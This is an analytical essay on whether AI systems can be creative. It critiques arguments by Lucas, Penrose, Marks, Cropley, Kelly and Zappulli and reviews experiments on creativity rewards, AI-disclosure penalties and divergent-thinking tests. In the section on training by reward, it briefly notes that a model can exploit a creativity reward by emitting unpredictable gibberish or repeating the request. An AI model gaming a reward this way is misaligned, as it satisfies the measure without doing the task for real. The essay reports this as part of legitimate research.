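Lucas and Penrose wrote about mathematical understanding. Marks (2026) extends the claim to creativity, emotions and understanding in *Non-Computable You*, the abstract of a talk based on his book. He says these are beyond AI "both now and in the future", and compares this limit to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge.

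He concludes from this that AI will never improve itself into superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. In the Mind Matters interview *One Thing We Can Know About Computers*, he argues that to write a better AI, an AI would have to do something its original programmer did not intend. In his view, this would require creativity, which no computer can have, so a superintelligence produced this way "is never going to happen".

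His crucial premise is that creativity is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce it. An interview with him in Mind Matters (2020) starts from Turing's proof that no program can answer certain questions about all other programs, then moves to creativity, sentience and consciousness, which are "probably" things no program can simulate. The "probably" is appropriate, because Turing's theorem is not about creativity. The theorem also gives people no clear advantage over programs. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture since the eighteenth century.

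In the later interview, Marks's evidence is that no computer has ever been creative. Even if that were true, it would be a generalisation from the machines built so far. Turing compared this kind of reasoning to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A note below the interview instead describes creativity as "what we don't know", so that anything reduced to a formula stops being creative "by definition". This makes creativity non-computable only by changing what the word means. A program could still design a better medicine or a better AI by a method its makers fully understood, and the result would work just as well.

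Self-improvement doesn't obviously require anything non-computable either. Genetic algorithms can improve other programs, and Samuel's checkers program improved its own play. Such improvements might stop long before superintelligence, but that would depend on how hard the next improvement was to find, which Turing's theorem does not settle.

The comparison with trisecting an angle is more useful than Marks may have intended. Mathematicians could prove that result because they had defined both the task and the permitted tools exactly, and nobody has done this for creativity. The proof also rules out only a perfect answer. Halving an angle again and again gives a quarter of it, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, and

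1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

After five terms, the error is about one three-thousandth of the original angle, which is small enough for carpentry. An exact solution is possible if the straightedge has two marks on it.

### What would follow if the argument succeeded

Lucas argued that for every machine there is a sentence that it cannot prove and a person can see to be true. Even if he is right, this would not show that people do better mathematics, let alone write better novels. Lucas himself granted that machines were superior in some respects, expected them to outdo human minds in others, and called the question they cannot answer "trivial". He claimed that minds and machines are different, which is much weaker than claiming that people will stay ahead.

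The argument also doesn't support the claim that humans are more creative. Lucas acknowledged that there is a standard procedure for constructing the unprovable sentence. Gödel's invention of the procedure was a great creative achievement, but applying it to another system is closer to routine. The theorem doesn't prevent a machine from finding a new proof of something people want to know, so the machine-made proofs of 2026 are consistent with it.

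A problem is non-computable if no single program can correctly answer all of its infinitely many cases. Any particular poem or proof, however, is a finite string of symbols, which some program could print. Penrose rejected a similar argument, that a computer could store all the right answers in advance, because somebody with understanding would first have to work them out. He was right that the existence of such a program doesn't mean anyone can find it. But whether engineers can find programs that produce good new work is a practical question that they can answer only by building programs and judging the results.

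In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot reach general intelligence because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023) responds that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He adds that a machine may not need a perfect model, and that perfection might even be unhelpful.

Lucas and Penrose also leave room for artificial minds. Lucas allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have "a mind of its own", but said it would then no longer count as a machine in his sense. Penrose thinks that human understanding depends on undiscovered physics, possibly at work in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. If so, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics. Most people would call either invention a robot, and the Gödelian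 argument does not rule out that it could be more creative than its makers.

Penrose predicted that careful questioning would eventually expose an ordinary computer's lack of genuine understanding. He also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" that he had written for a fictional robot mathematician. Chatbots now talk fluently about mathematics, including Gödel's theorem, although careful questioning can still reveal mistakes.

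## The argument that language models have a mathematical ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, has tried to calculate the maximum creativity of a language model. His result is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he places at the boundary between amateur and professional work. The Journal of Creative Behavior published his argument in November 2025 as *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Cropley doesn't claim to have found a limit on all machines, but his argument bears more directly on the performance reading of the popular claim because it concerns the quality of creative work.

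### How Cropley gets 0.25

Cropley starts from the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both effective and original. According to Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, he models creativity C as effectiveness E multiplied by novelty N:

C = E × N.

E and N both range from 0 to 1. Multiplying them is reasonable because a product that completely lacks one quality then scores zero, however much it has of the other.

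He then considers how a language model continues the phrase "The cat sat on the". The most likely next word is "mat". Cropley counts it as highly effective because it makes sense, but not as novel, because everybody expects it. "Growling cloud" would be novel but probably nonsensical. He concludes that a model can gain novelty only by giving up effectiveness, and he represents this with a straight line:

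N = 1 − E.

Substituting this into the first formula gives

C = E(1 − E) = 1/4 − (E − 1/2)².

A square is never negative, so C is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when E is 1/2. A completion with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores 0.09, and one with 0.2 scores 0.16. The algebra is correct, so any mistake must be in the assumptions.

### From 0.25 to the level of an amateur

To say what 0.25 means, Cropley uses the Four C model, which Kaufman and Beghetto published in 2009. It divides creativity into four levels, which they illustrate with examples from schools in ASCD's *Fundamentals of Creativity*:

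- Mini-c is personal insight, such as a second-grader's new idea about how to solve a maths problem.
- Little-c is everyday creativity, such as a class project that combines a history lesson with stories gathered from local elders.
- Pro-C is expert creativity, such as the idea of the flipped classroom, which came from two teachers.
- Big-C is legendary creativity.

Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between little-c and Pro-C, but these levels are descriptions without scores. To find the boundary on his scale, somebody would have to measure the effectiveness and novelty of many amateur and professional works, multiply the two numbers for each work, and see where the groups separate. The ceiling would also seem much further from amateur level if Cropley had used the square root of E × N, which would raise it to 0.5 without changing how any works rank.

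Dolan reports that Cropley also cites studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. This is useful evidence about the models in those studies, but it doesn't depend on the formula. It also doesn't fit the mapping very well, because if most people are amateurs, the boundary between amateur and professional work should be well above the 50th percentile. What the percentile means also depends on who the humans were, since beating 45 percent of published novelists would be impressive. Comparing fine-tuned models with trained writers is a more direct test of whether models can reach professional standards.

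In the University of South Australia's announcement (2025), Cropley describes the cap in yet another way, as "the level of an average human". He adds that about 60 percent of people are below average in creativity, which he thinks explains why so many people believe chatbots are creative. A majority can be below average if a few very creative people pull the average up.

### The straight line

Dolan lists the paper's linear approximation, which simplifies more complex ideas from information theory, as one of its limitations. But the figure of 0.25 comes entirely from that approximation. In each relation in the following table, novelty falls from 1 to 0 as effectiveness rises from 0 to 1, so they all express the same general trade-off.

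| Assumed relation | Highest possible creativity | Effectiveness at that point |
|---|---|---|
| N = (1 − E)² | 0.148 | 0.33 |
| N = 1 − E | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| N = 1 − E² | 0.385 | 0.58 |
| N = 1 − E¹⁰ | 0.715 | 0.79 |

In the third row, for example, C = E − E³, which peaks at E = 1/√3. The way a language model works gives no reason to choose the second row over the others, and a steep enough curve brings the ceiling arbitrarily close to 1.

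The trade-off itself seems to be real. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), a study of a method for making models' answers less predictable, used the Alternate Uses Task, in which one lists unusual uses for a common object. Originality and usefulness ratings of the baseline answers had a correlation of −0.49, so more original answers tended to be less useful. But a linear relationship accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24), and N = 1 − E would require a correlation of exactly −1.

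Even a perfect negative correlation between novelty and effectiveness wouldn't be enough to give Cropley's result, which depends on the particular line that relates them. If novelty were 1 − E/2, where E is effectiveness, it would still fall in a straight line as effectiveness rose, but a fully effective product would have a novelty of 0.5 and score 0.5, twice his maximum.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) asked models for words that were far apart in meaning but still related to a cue word, then plotted each model's average novelty against its average appropriateness. More basic models had high novelty and the lowest appropriateness, while advanced models were more balanced. The study also marked the models that no other model beat on both measures. If models followed Cropley's line, this would include all of them, because any gain in one quality would bring an equal loss in the other.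 If some models can beat others on both, better engineering can raise the ceiling.

### Likely words are not always effective

Cropley also treats a word's probability as a measure of how well it works. But the probability a model gives a word depends on the model's training and the text so far, while how well the word works depends on what the writing is for. "Mat" works in a book that teaches children to read, but it may be the worst choice in a comic poem. And if most people who write about some question get the answer wrong, a model that has learned only to predict their text will probably get it wrong too.

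An unlikely word can also be exactly right. "The cat sat on the verdict" sounds like nonsense by itself, but it is funny and apt in a story after a page about a judge who works at home, has just finished writing up a difficult case, and can't find the last sheet. A model given that page can assign "verdict" a much higher probability than it would after "The cat sat on the" alone.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, build a theory of good writing on this difference. They propose that excellent choices are improbable to someone who doesn't know the context but almost inevitable once all the demands of character, plot, theme and wording are in place. They measure this with mutual information:

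I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about a writing choice before one knows the constraints Y, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows them. For a single word, the corresponding calculation compares two probabilities. If "verdict" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 without the story and 1 in 5 with it, the context reduces its surprise from log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, a difference of 14.3 bits. Random nonsense would score low because it would stay surprising even in context.

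Their example is a scene in the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective insults a woman because he takes her for a prostitute whose surgery has made her look like a film star, but she is the star herself. The mistake surprises the audience, yet it follows from the prostitution ring he is investigating, his ignorance of Hollywood, and his partner's taste for mischief.

Zou and Xu tested the theory on 20 pairs of literary passages, each containing a good passage and a deliberately worsened version, using a small language model to estimate the probabilities. The good passage scored higher in every pair. This is an easy test, since spoiling a passage is likely to weaken its links with its context. Zou and Xu also overstate their case when they suggest that tight constraints automatically produce surprise. "Once upon a" leaves almost no choice about the next word, but "time" is not surprising. Still,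 some cases in which surprise and fit rise together would be enough to show that N = 1 − E isn't a general law.

### Likely words can make an unlikely text

Cropley's calculation concerns a single next token, but people judge whole poems, stories and proofs. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it:

p(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

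Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Each token is highly predictable, but the probability of the complete text is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. The model would hardly ever produce the same text again, and it may well be that nobody has written it before.

This doesn't make the text original in any interesting way, because almost every long text is improbable, even a dull email, and many of the alternatives to it would say the same thing in slightly different words. Models' answers often resemble one another in this way. But the multiplication does show that the predictability of each step is a separate question from the novelty of the whole text.

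A work can be novel because of how its parts fit together, even if none of its words is surprising, and a score for each word would miss this kind of novelty. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, give the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." All the words are ordinary, and "sneakers" is a common answer to a question about shoes. The creative part was finding "shoes" and "spies", two unrelated words that "sneakers" connects, which the riddle's inventor had to do before writing the question.

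### Whether the formula would also cap people

According to Dolan, Cropley deliberately analysed the creative product rather than its maker's psychology or surroundings. A product judged this way must get the same score whoever made it. If a novelist and a model both write "The cat sat on the verdict" in the same story, "verdict" has the same probability, effectiveness and novelty either way. If N = 1 − E holds for the sentence, the novelist can't score more than 0.25 either.

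Cropley believes that people can exceed the limit because they sometimes make things that are both very novel and very effective. They certainly do, but this means that N = 1 − E isn't true of creative products in general, so he has to show that models never make such things. His reason is that models select words by probability, whereas a person can choose an unlikely word because it fits. But a model's probabilities can depend on how well a word fits, as the example of the judge's cat shows, so selecting words by probability doesn't prevent a model from making something both novel and effective.

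The argument would be stronger if it compared how much effectiveness people and models lose as their work becomes more novel. People face this trade-off too, since a writer who abandons every convention usually loses most readers. If measurements showed that models lose effectiveness much faster than professional writers, Cropley would have evidence of a gap between those writers and the models tested, but not of a mathematical limit.

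Some of his critics argue no more carefully than he does. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* quotes Iliya Rybchin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who calls the ceiling a maths error. He argues that if creativity means connecting unconnected dots, "the entity with the most dots wins." But having more material helps only if something can find the combinations worth keeping, which an encyclopedia, for example, can't do.

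### Drafting, choosing and rewards

Cropley's model assumes that the software always picks the most probable token or samples in a simple way. Dolan reports this assumption as another limitation, along with the model's omission of different prompting strategies and human editing. The model leaves out much of how people and companies use language models.

The argument omits selection. James Lei, the chief executive of a legal technology company, told Live Science that creativity is "generation plus selection against a purpose". If only 1 in 100 of a model's drafts is excellent, the chance that 300 independent drafts include at least one excellent draft is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If every output had to obey C = E(1 − E), even the best of those drafts would score no more than 0.25. Selection can help because real answers vary in quality at the same level of novelty, as the correlation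 of −0.49 implies.

A person or program still has to recognise the excellent draft. In mathematics and programming, a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct) can often do this. No verifier can reliably pick the best of 300 short stories, so selection is a weaker reply to Cropley in literature than in mathematics.

The other omission is training by reward. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, designed a reward that favours value and originality together. They calculate the two from different probabilities:

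- Value is log p(request | answer), which is high when one could easily guess the request from the answer.
- Originality is −log p(answer | request), which is high when one could not have guessed the answer from the request.

A response can be both unpredictable and appropriate to the request. If somebody asks for a sonnet and receives one about a jealous lighthouse, nobody could have predicted the subject, but the poem is still clearly what they asked for.

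Franceschelli and Musolesi used this reward to train a small version of Llama, Meta's open language model, and tested it on a benchmark that collects ten answers to each prompt. The average number of clearly different answers rose from 4.31 to 8.71, while the quality score barely changed, going from 3.90 to 3.89. When they also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, it averaged 7.13 different answers and its quality score rose to 4.88.

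These figures don't directly refute the trade-off, because the quality score gives no credit for repeated answers. About twice as many different answers earned the same total, so the typical one had probably become worse. In a separate poetry experiment with a larger Llama model, the method reduced the longest passage that the model reproduced from a collection of existing poems from 149 tokens to 8, but the poems also followed the requested forms less often. Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that a model can exploit the reward by producing unpredictable gibberish or by repeating the request. Training can therefore alter the trade-off but hasn't eliminated it.

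### Training towards the expected

Cropley's best point, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that a language model first learns by predicting existing text, so this training favours what people have already written. Later training with rewards can move the model away from that, but it can also make its answers more alike if people or automatic checks keep rewarding the same kind of response.

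*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, the "creative paradox". If training rewards a model for an original answer, the model becomes more likely to repeat that answer, which is then no longer original. The problem doesn't arise in arithmetic, where a model should repeat a correct answer.

To avoid it, they trained one model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for a second model that wrote the answer. Only the first model learned from the rewards, so training never directly reinforced a particular answer. For a prompt about what a time traveller would notice first, the second model described a sky of swirling colours and floating platforms when it had no primer. Given a primer with the instruction to describe one object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described a carved obsidian tablet with strands of an impossible metal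 in its cracks.

Albalak and colleagues collected 64 answers to each of 100 prompts and counted those that were good and differed from both the original model's usual answers and one another. They found an average of 22.8 per prompt with the primers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that rewarded the answering model directly. The average quality score fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. When they gave one of the direct methods up to eight times as many answers to learn from, its results improved and then got worse, as the creative paradox would predict.

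Another language model judged the quality, and "novel" meant new for this model rather than new to the world, so the experiment doesn't show that the model reached a professional level. Albalak and colleagues are impatient with progress so far, and ask where the cured diseases and revolutionary technologies are after billions of dollars of spending.

Nagarajan and colleagues found a different weakness, in next-token prediction itself. In one test, they trained a model on groups of three symbols, each made up of two "siblings" followed by the "parent" that linked them, like "shoes", "spies" and "sneakers" in the riddle. The model then had to produce new groups. The sensible method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. But during training, the model is always given the siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up what they have in common and never learns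 to plan.

The model then has to learn directly which siblings go together, which takes far more data. With 10 parents that have 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children, but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The models often repeated groups from their training data. A model trained to predict all the symbols together produced nearly five times as large a share of valid, new and distinct groups on this test and a similar one. These are toy problems, and the researchers don't claim that their argument covers models trained by reward. Still, the results support the suspicion that learning one token at a time discourages some kinds of originality.

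Cropley told the University of South Australia that models can never reach professional or expert standards "under current design principles", and that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture that produces ideas not tied to past statistical patterns. So even if the ceiling is real, his argument can't support a claim about every future robot. A new architecture may also be unnecessary. Albalak and colleagues used two copies of an ordinary language model, and Nagarajan and colleagues got their fivefold improvement from an existing model by changing what it had to predict during training.

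## The argument from lived experience, bodies and social recognition

A new training method could raise the ceiling that Cropley calculated, but it wouldn't give a language model a body, a life or a place in a human community. Some defenders of the claim think creativity requires one of these. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that great creative work changes a community's standards, and that nobody can properly see a machine's work as changing them. The philosopher Davide Zappulli argues that creativity needs a living body that perceives the world. Others argue that a creator has to intend something, risk something and answer for the result.

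### Kelly on recognition

Kelly's main example in *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who conducted a concert in Vienna in 1913 at which the audience rioted. Schoenberg arranged the twelve notes of the scale by rules that let none of them dominate, and his techniques were later used in film scores, Broadway musicals and jazz. A toddler at a piano can also play notes in a new order, but Kelly considers Schoenberg's innovation different because a community eventually accepted it as good and people could find in it "a vision of what the world should be".

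His argument against machines runs roughly as follows:

1. The highest kind of creativity changes a community's standards, such as its idea of what music is.
2. Such a change counts as creative only if people can interpret the work as expressing a vision of human good.
3. People who know that a work came from an algorithm cannot properly interpret it that way.
4. Therefore machines cannot have the highest kind of creativity.

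Kelly concedes that engineers could easily build a program that changes its own rules of composition and writes music as unfamiliar to us as Schoenberg's was to the Viennese. He also allows that a machine might write music in Bach's style that some experts prefer to Bach's own. He says his claim "is not absolute" because it depends on our culture's norms. People may one day regard machines as so superior that they naturally call them creative, though Kelly thinks they would be denigrating themselves by doing so.

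The third premise needs the most support. Kelly compares the machine to a monkey that happens to type out *Othello*, producing a great play only by accident. But a language model's successes are not accidents in the same way, because it can write one competent scene about jealousy after another, while the monkey's next attempt would be gibberish.

Kelly could reply that reliable success still isn't a vision, because an algorithm is not a moral agent and has no view about how people should live. This reply is reasonable, but it gives the community's judgment little weight. If audiences embraced a machine's new style for a century, Kelly would have to say they were wrong about the machine. His conclusion would then rest on a theory of what algorithms are, regardless of how widely people recognized the machine's work.

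Kelly mostly limits his claim to deep learning, the training of large networks that underlies today's AI, and to its computational successors. He dismisses speculation about entirely different future systems as "mythmaking". That is a fair criticism of people who make grand promises about machines they can't describe, but it applies equally to anyone who says no such machine will ever be creative.

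### Whether Kelly's argument covers mathematics

Kelly accepts that AlphaGo is creative in an important sense, but he discounts its success because a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins, so no player can change what "good" means in Go. He also argues that no machine could massively surpass people at mathematics, even though its standard seems similarly fixed, since a proof is either valid or invalid. Suppose a machine produces a purported proof of a famous open problem. Kelly says that if mathematicians can understand it, the machine hasn't massively surpassed them, and if even the best of them can't, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone.

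The first half of this dilemma is weak because following a proof is much easier than finding one. In a week, a machine might solve fifty problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, with proofs that a good student could follow. It would then be far better than people at finding proofs, even though people could understand the results.

The second half is more persuasive. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked thousands of types of map, far too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians who accept such a result are trusting a process that might contain errors. A proof-checking program removes some of this worry, because mathematicians can study the program and then trust it with proofs too long to read. They still wouldn't know *why* the theorem was true, and Kelly is right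 that this would be a real loss. But an engineer could use the theorem whether or not mathematicians called the argument for it a proof. Kelly also allows that a new kind of music may take generations to be accepted, and it is unclear why a difficult proof shouldn't be given as long.

His argument fits new mathematical concepts better than it fits theorems. He points out that Srinivasa Ramanujan, Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck introduced new forms of reasoning and had to convince their colleagues that these were significant. The importance of a concept, unlike the truth of a theorem, depends partly on other people's approval, so mathematicians could in principle refuse to adopt a machine's concepts. They would probably find it hard to keep refusing if the concepts helped them prove things they cared about.

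### Zappulli on seeing things differently

Zappulli's *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* starts from a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). A king gives a man called Huizi a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. Huizi tries to use it as a water container but can't lift it. He splits it to make a ladle, which is too big to scoop into anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

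On Zappulli's reading, Huizi fails because he only runs through the uses for gourds that his culture has taught him. The *Zhuangzi* describes reality both as having a natural pattern and as a "big clump" that people can carve up in different ways. Zappulli takes this to mean that the world has a structure of its own but doesn't dictate how we should represent it, much as one inkblot can look like different things to different people. His argument then has these steps:

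1. Creativity is the ability to see something in a new way that suits the situation.
2. This happens in perception, at a more basic level than the combining of ideas that Boden described.
3. Seeing in new ways requires a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it.
4. A language model only composes tokens it already has, so genuine creativity is beyond it.

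People can accept the philosophy of the *Zhuangzi* without accepting all of this. *Creativity and Yóu* (2022) finds a different idea of creativity in the same tradition, centred on spontaneity and "wandering", and applies it to scientific inquiry.

A good objection is that Huizi's problem closely resembles the Alternate Uses Task. He could describe the gourd to a chatbot, and a suggestion to float in it would solve his problem even if the chatbot had never seen water. Zappulli can answer that the description would contain what Huizi had learned by lifting and scooping, and that the chatbot's knowledge of boats would come from people who had used them.

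Some evidence supports this reply. The German broadcaster DW reports that a study led by Qihui Xu of Ohio State University found language models poor at representing concepts with a sensory or motor component. Xu's example is a flower, which a model can't smell or touch. This weakness is a reason to give a machine better senses, but it doesn't show that the machine has to be alive.

### Would a robot meet the condition?

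A robot with cameras, arms and touch sensors might have to find a use for gourds. It might fill one with water and be unable to lift it, then try and fail to scoop with half of another. It might then push a third into a pond, notice that it floats, and load it with cargo. Such a robot would have a body, interact with the world, and experiment with different ways of treating an object. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes even software agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out plans, as perceiving when their input includes information about their surroundings. That is a limited kind of perception, and there is a much stronger case that a robot perceives if it can turn a gourd over and feel its weight.

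The robot would still not be alive, and Zappulli treats creativity as exclusive to living beings. If "living" means made of cells, this condition excludes every ordinary robot, but he would have to explain why noticing that a gourd floats requires cells.

"Living" could also mean having needs. A gourd looks like a container to a thirsty person, but it might look like a boat to someone trapped by a flood. This plausibly explains how living creatures come to see things in new ways, but a robot that has to cross a river to reach its charger also has a use for a boat. A defender of the argument might answer that the robot wouldn't mind if its battery ran out, and that its designers merely gave it a target. That may well be true, but a target seems to be enough to give the robot a reason to see the gourd as a boat.

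### Intention, stakes and responsibility

In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* (2025), the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher argues that true creativity arises from things mattering, whereas AI has no will to live and desires nothing. Live Science quotes more practical versions of the argument. Jack Shaw, who tests language models for marketing work, says that humans lead if creativity includes "taking responsibility for risky choices that could fail". Alesha Brown, who runs publishing and production companies, gives the example of someone who risks losing relationships by making a film or writing a book that might free other people.

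The shared argument has two premises. The first is that creating something requires making it for one's own reasons and being answerable for it. The second is that a machine has no reasons of its own, because nothing matters to it and it loses nothing when its work fails. The conclusion is that a machine doesn't create, however good its output. Brown calls this "an argument about agency and depth" and not a proof that AI can never match or surpass humans.

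One can object that stakes are facts about the maker and may not affect the work. A poet who risks prison to write a poem is brave, but that doesn't make the poem better. Stakes can also make people timid. Harold Cohen lacked the courage to use some of the colour schemes produced by his program AARON, which had no stake in the result. Caring doesn't guarantee originality either. IAI TV's *Information and data will never deliver creativity*, another edition of De Jaegher's essay, quotes de Jong, who has recorded music in studios, as saying that people are "much more generic than we think".

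Defenders of the claim have a stronger argument if they appeal to caring rather than bravery. People who care about a work will revise it for months and throw away drafts that are merely acceptable, as Holyoak did with his poem. If a machine can't care, it may stop too early or keep the wrong draft. Software agents can already test and rewrite a program until it meets every stated requirement, even though they have nothing at stake. But caring might matter more for a novel, because no program can test whether a novel is finished.

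Responsibility is easier to supply. An editor who publishes a machine's story can answer for it, just as a newspaper answers for an anonymous article. Readers then have someone to blame, although this doesn't make the machine an author.

Making art may also be valuable because of what it does to the maker. The Brighter Side of News' *The age of AI is forcing humanity to rethink what it means* describes a paper by Amit Raphael Zoran of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who argues that AI has separated sophisticated results from the training they used to require. A painter learns to notice light and colour through years of practice, which someone who generates an illustration can skip. Zoran's point gives people a good reason to keep painting even if machines paint better. He grants that viewers may still find meaning in the machine's picture.

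### The same work with a different label

Researchers can test how much recognition depends on beliefs about the maker by asking people to rate the same work under different labels. Any difference in the ratings must come from the label.

Raj, Berg and Seamans report the largest set of such experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who mostly read poems and stories by ChatGPT. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent when readers believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

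Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that the researchers tried to eliminate this penalty by varying the narrator and the mood, giving the software a name and a gender, and asking some readers to judge coherence and logic instead of art. They also presented some stories as the work of a person using AI as a tool. Nothing reliably reduced the penalty, and the best explanation the researchers found was that readers thought the writing less authentic. Raj told Dolan that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

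A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when there was no label. The gap between the two labels is about 4 percent, close to what Raj and colleagues found but too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The label greatly changed how long readers thought the story had taken to write, from 6 minutes for Claude to 148 minutes for a typical human author. Readers who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more.

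Studies of visual art show a similar pattern. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis of dozens of earlier results, found that knowing AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour, and on their emotions and liking. The effect on meaning, which includes judgements of profundity and creativity, was moderate. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger among older people and in online studies, and nearly vanished in some settings. De Rooij warned that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may have provoked stronger reactions than artists' ordinary use of AI would.

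Most of these experiments can't show whether the real maker matters, because designs of this kind usually keep the real source constant, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) varied both the real composer and the label. They took four pieces by composers such as Beethoven and Ravel, used AI software to make a counterpart to each, and played all eight pieces to 300 people with labels that were sometimes false. Listeners imagined a story 57 percent of the time when the music was labelled "Human" and 50 percent when it was labelled "AI". The actual composer made no detectable difference. That isn't strong evidence that the AI's music was as good, since the clips lasted only a minute, used synthesised pianos and included just four pieces by each kind of composer.

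### What people recognise when nobody tells them

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made, and then named their favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other participants said this of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. It was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

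Even among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37 percent picked an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it. The pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably much better than typical AI images. The test doesn't show whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made or thought so because they liked it. Either way, these viewers responded to AI-made pictures as they would to human art. Participants who explained their guesses with remarks such as "seems to have artistic vision" had usually guessed that the maker was human.

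This is awkward for Kelly, because people can evidently find a vision in a machine's work as long as they don't know where it came from. He would answer that they were deceived and should change their minds when they find out. That answer has some merit. A memoir loses much of its value if the author invented the events, even though the text is the same. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* also cites studies in which learning about a human artist's skill or intended message increased people's interest and understanding. So when people rate work lower because it is labeled as AI-made, the reason may not be simple prejudice.

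But the penalty isn't evidence that machines are less creative. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research found it especially among people who already believed that creativity is uniquely human, so it partly reflects the belief in dispute. Crediting a human can raise ratings even when readers who don't know the author prefer the AI's work. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, people who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI's at 5.30 out of 7 and the human poets' at 4.18. In other groups, readers rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them. These were ordinary readers, and experts might have preferred the human poems.

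### Which arguments predict worse work

If Kelly is right, machines lack a kind of authorship, but their work isn't necessarily worse. His argument might lead people to keep thinking more highly of human artists, much as some buyers prefer a handmade chair to an identical one from a factory. That advantage would last only as long as the preference did, and it wouldn't extend to medicines or bridges, which people value mainly because they work.

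Zappulli's argument also concerns performance. If machines can't see things in new ways, they should fail when familiar solutions stop working, as Huizi did. A machine that kept finding good new uses for unfamiliar objects would count against his argument, which makes it more open to refutation than Kelly's. To extend it to every robot, he would need evidence that machines with good sensors and bodies still fail at such problems because they are not alive. Without that evidence, the argument supports at most a human lead over machines that depend on people's descriptions of the world.

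The argument from stakes supports either reading, depending on why stakes matter. If they matter because a creator must be answerable for the work, the argument concerns only authorship. But if they matter because people who care produce better work, machines should do worse wherever caring helps and nothing else can replace it. Experiments that change only the label on a work can't test that prediction, because everyone in them judges the same work. To test it, judges would have to assess works by people and works by machines without knowing which are which.

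## Tests that compare people and language models

Psychologists have tested people's creativity for decades, and researchers now give some of the same tests to language models. Two popular tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in answer to an open question. Both are quick and easy to score, so researchers can compare answers from thousands of people with thousands of answers from models. But these tests don't measure whether people enjoy reading the results, so other researchers ask judges to compare stories and poems without telling them which ones a machine wrote.

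### Two tests of divergent thinking

The Alternate Uses Task (AUT) asks for unusual uses of an object. Grinding up a brick to colour paint, for example, is a less ordinary answer than using it as a doorstop. Researchers traditionally score how many ideas there are, how many kinds they fall into, and how original they are. They score originality using human raters or semantic distance, which measures how far apart two words or texts are in meaning.

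The psychologist Jay Olson devised the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, a highly creative person might choose words like "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane", while someone of average creativity might choose "cat", "dog" and "hamster".

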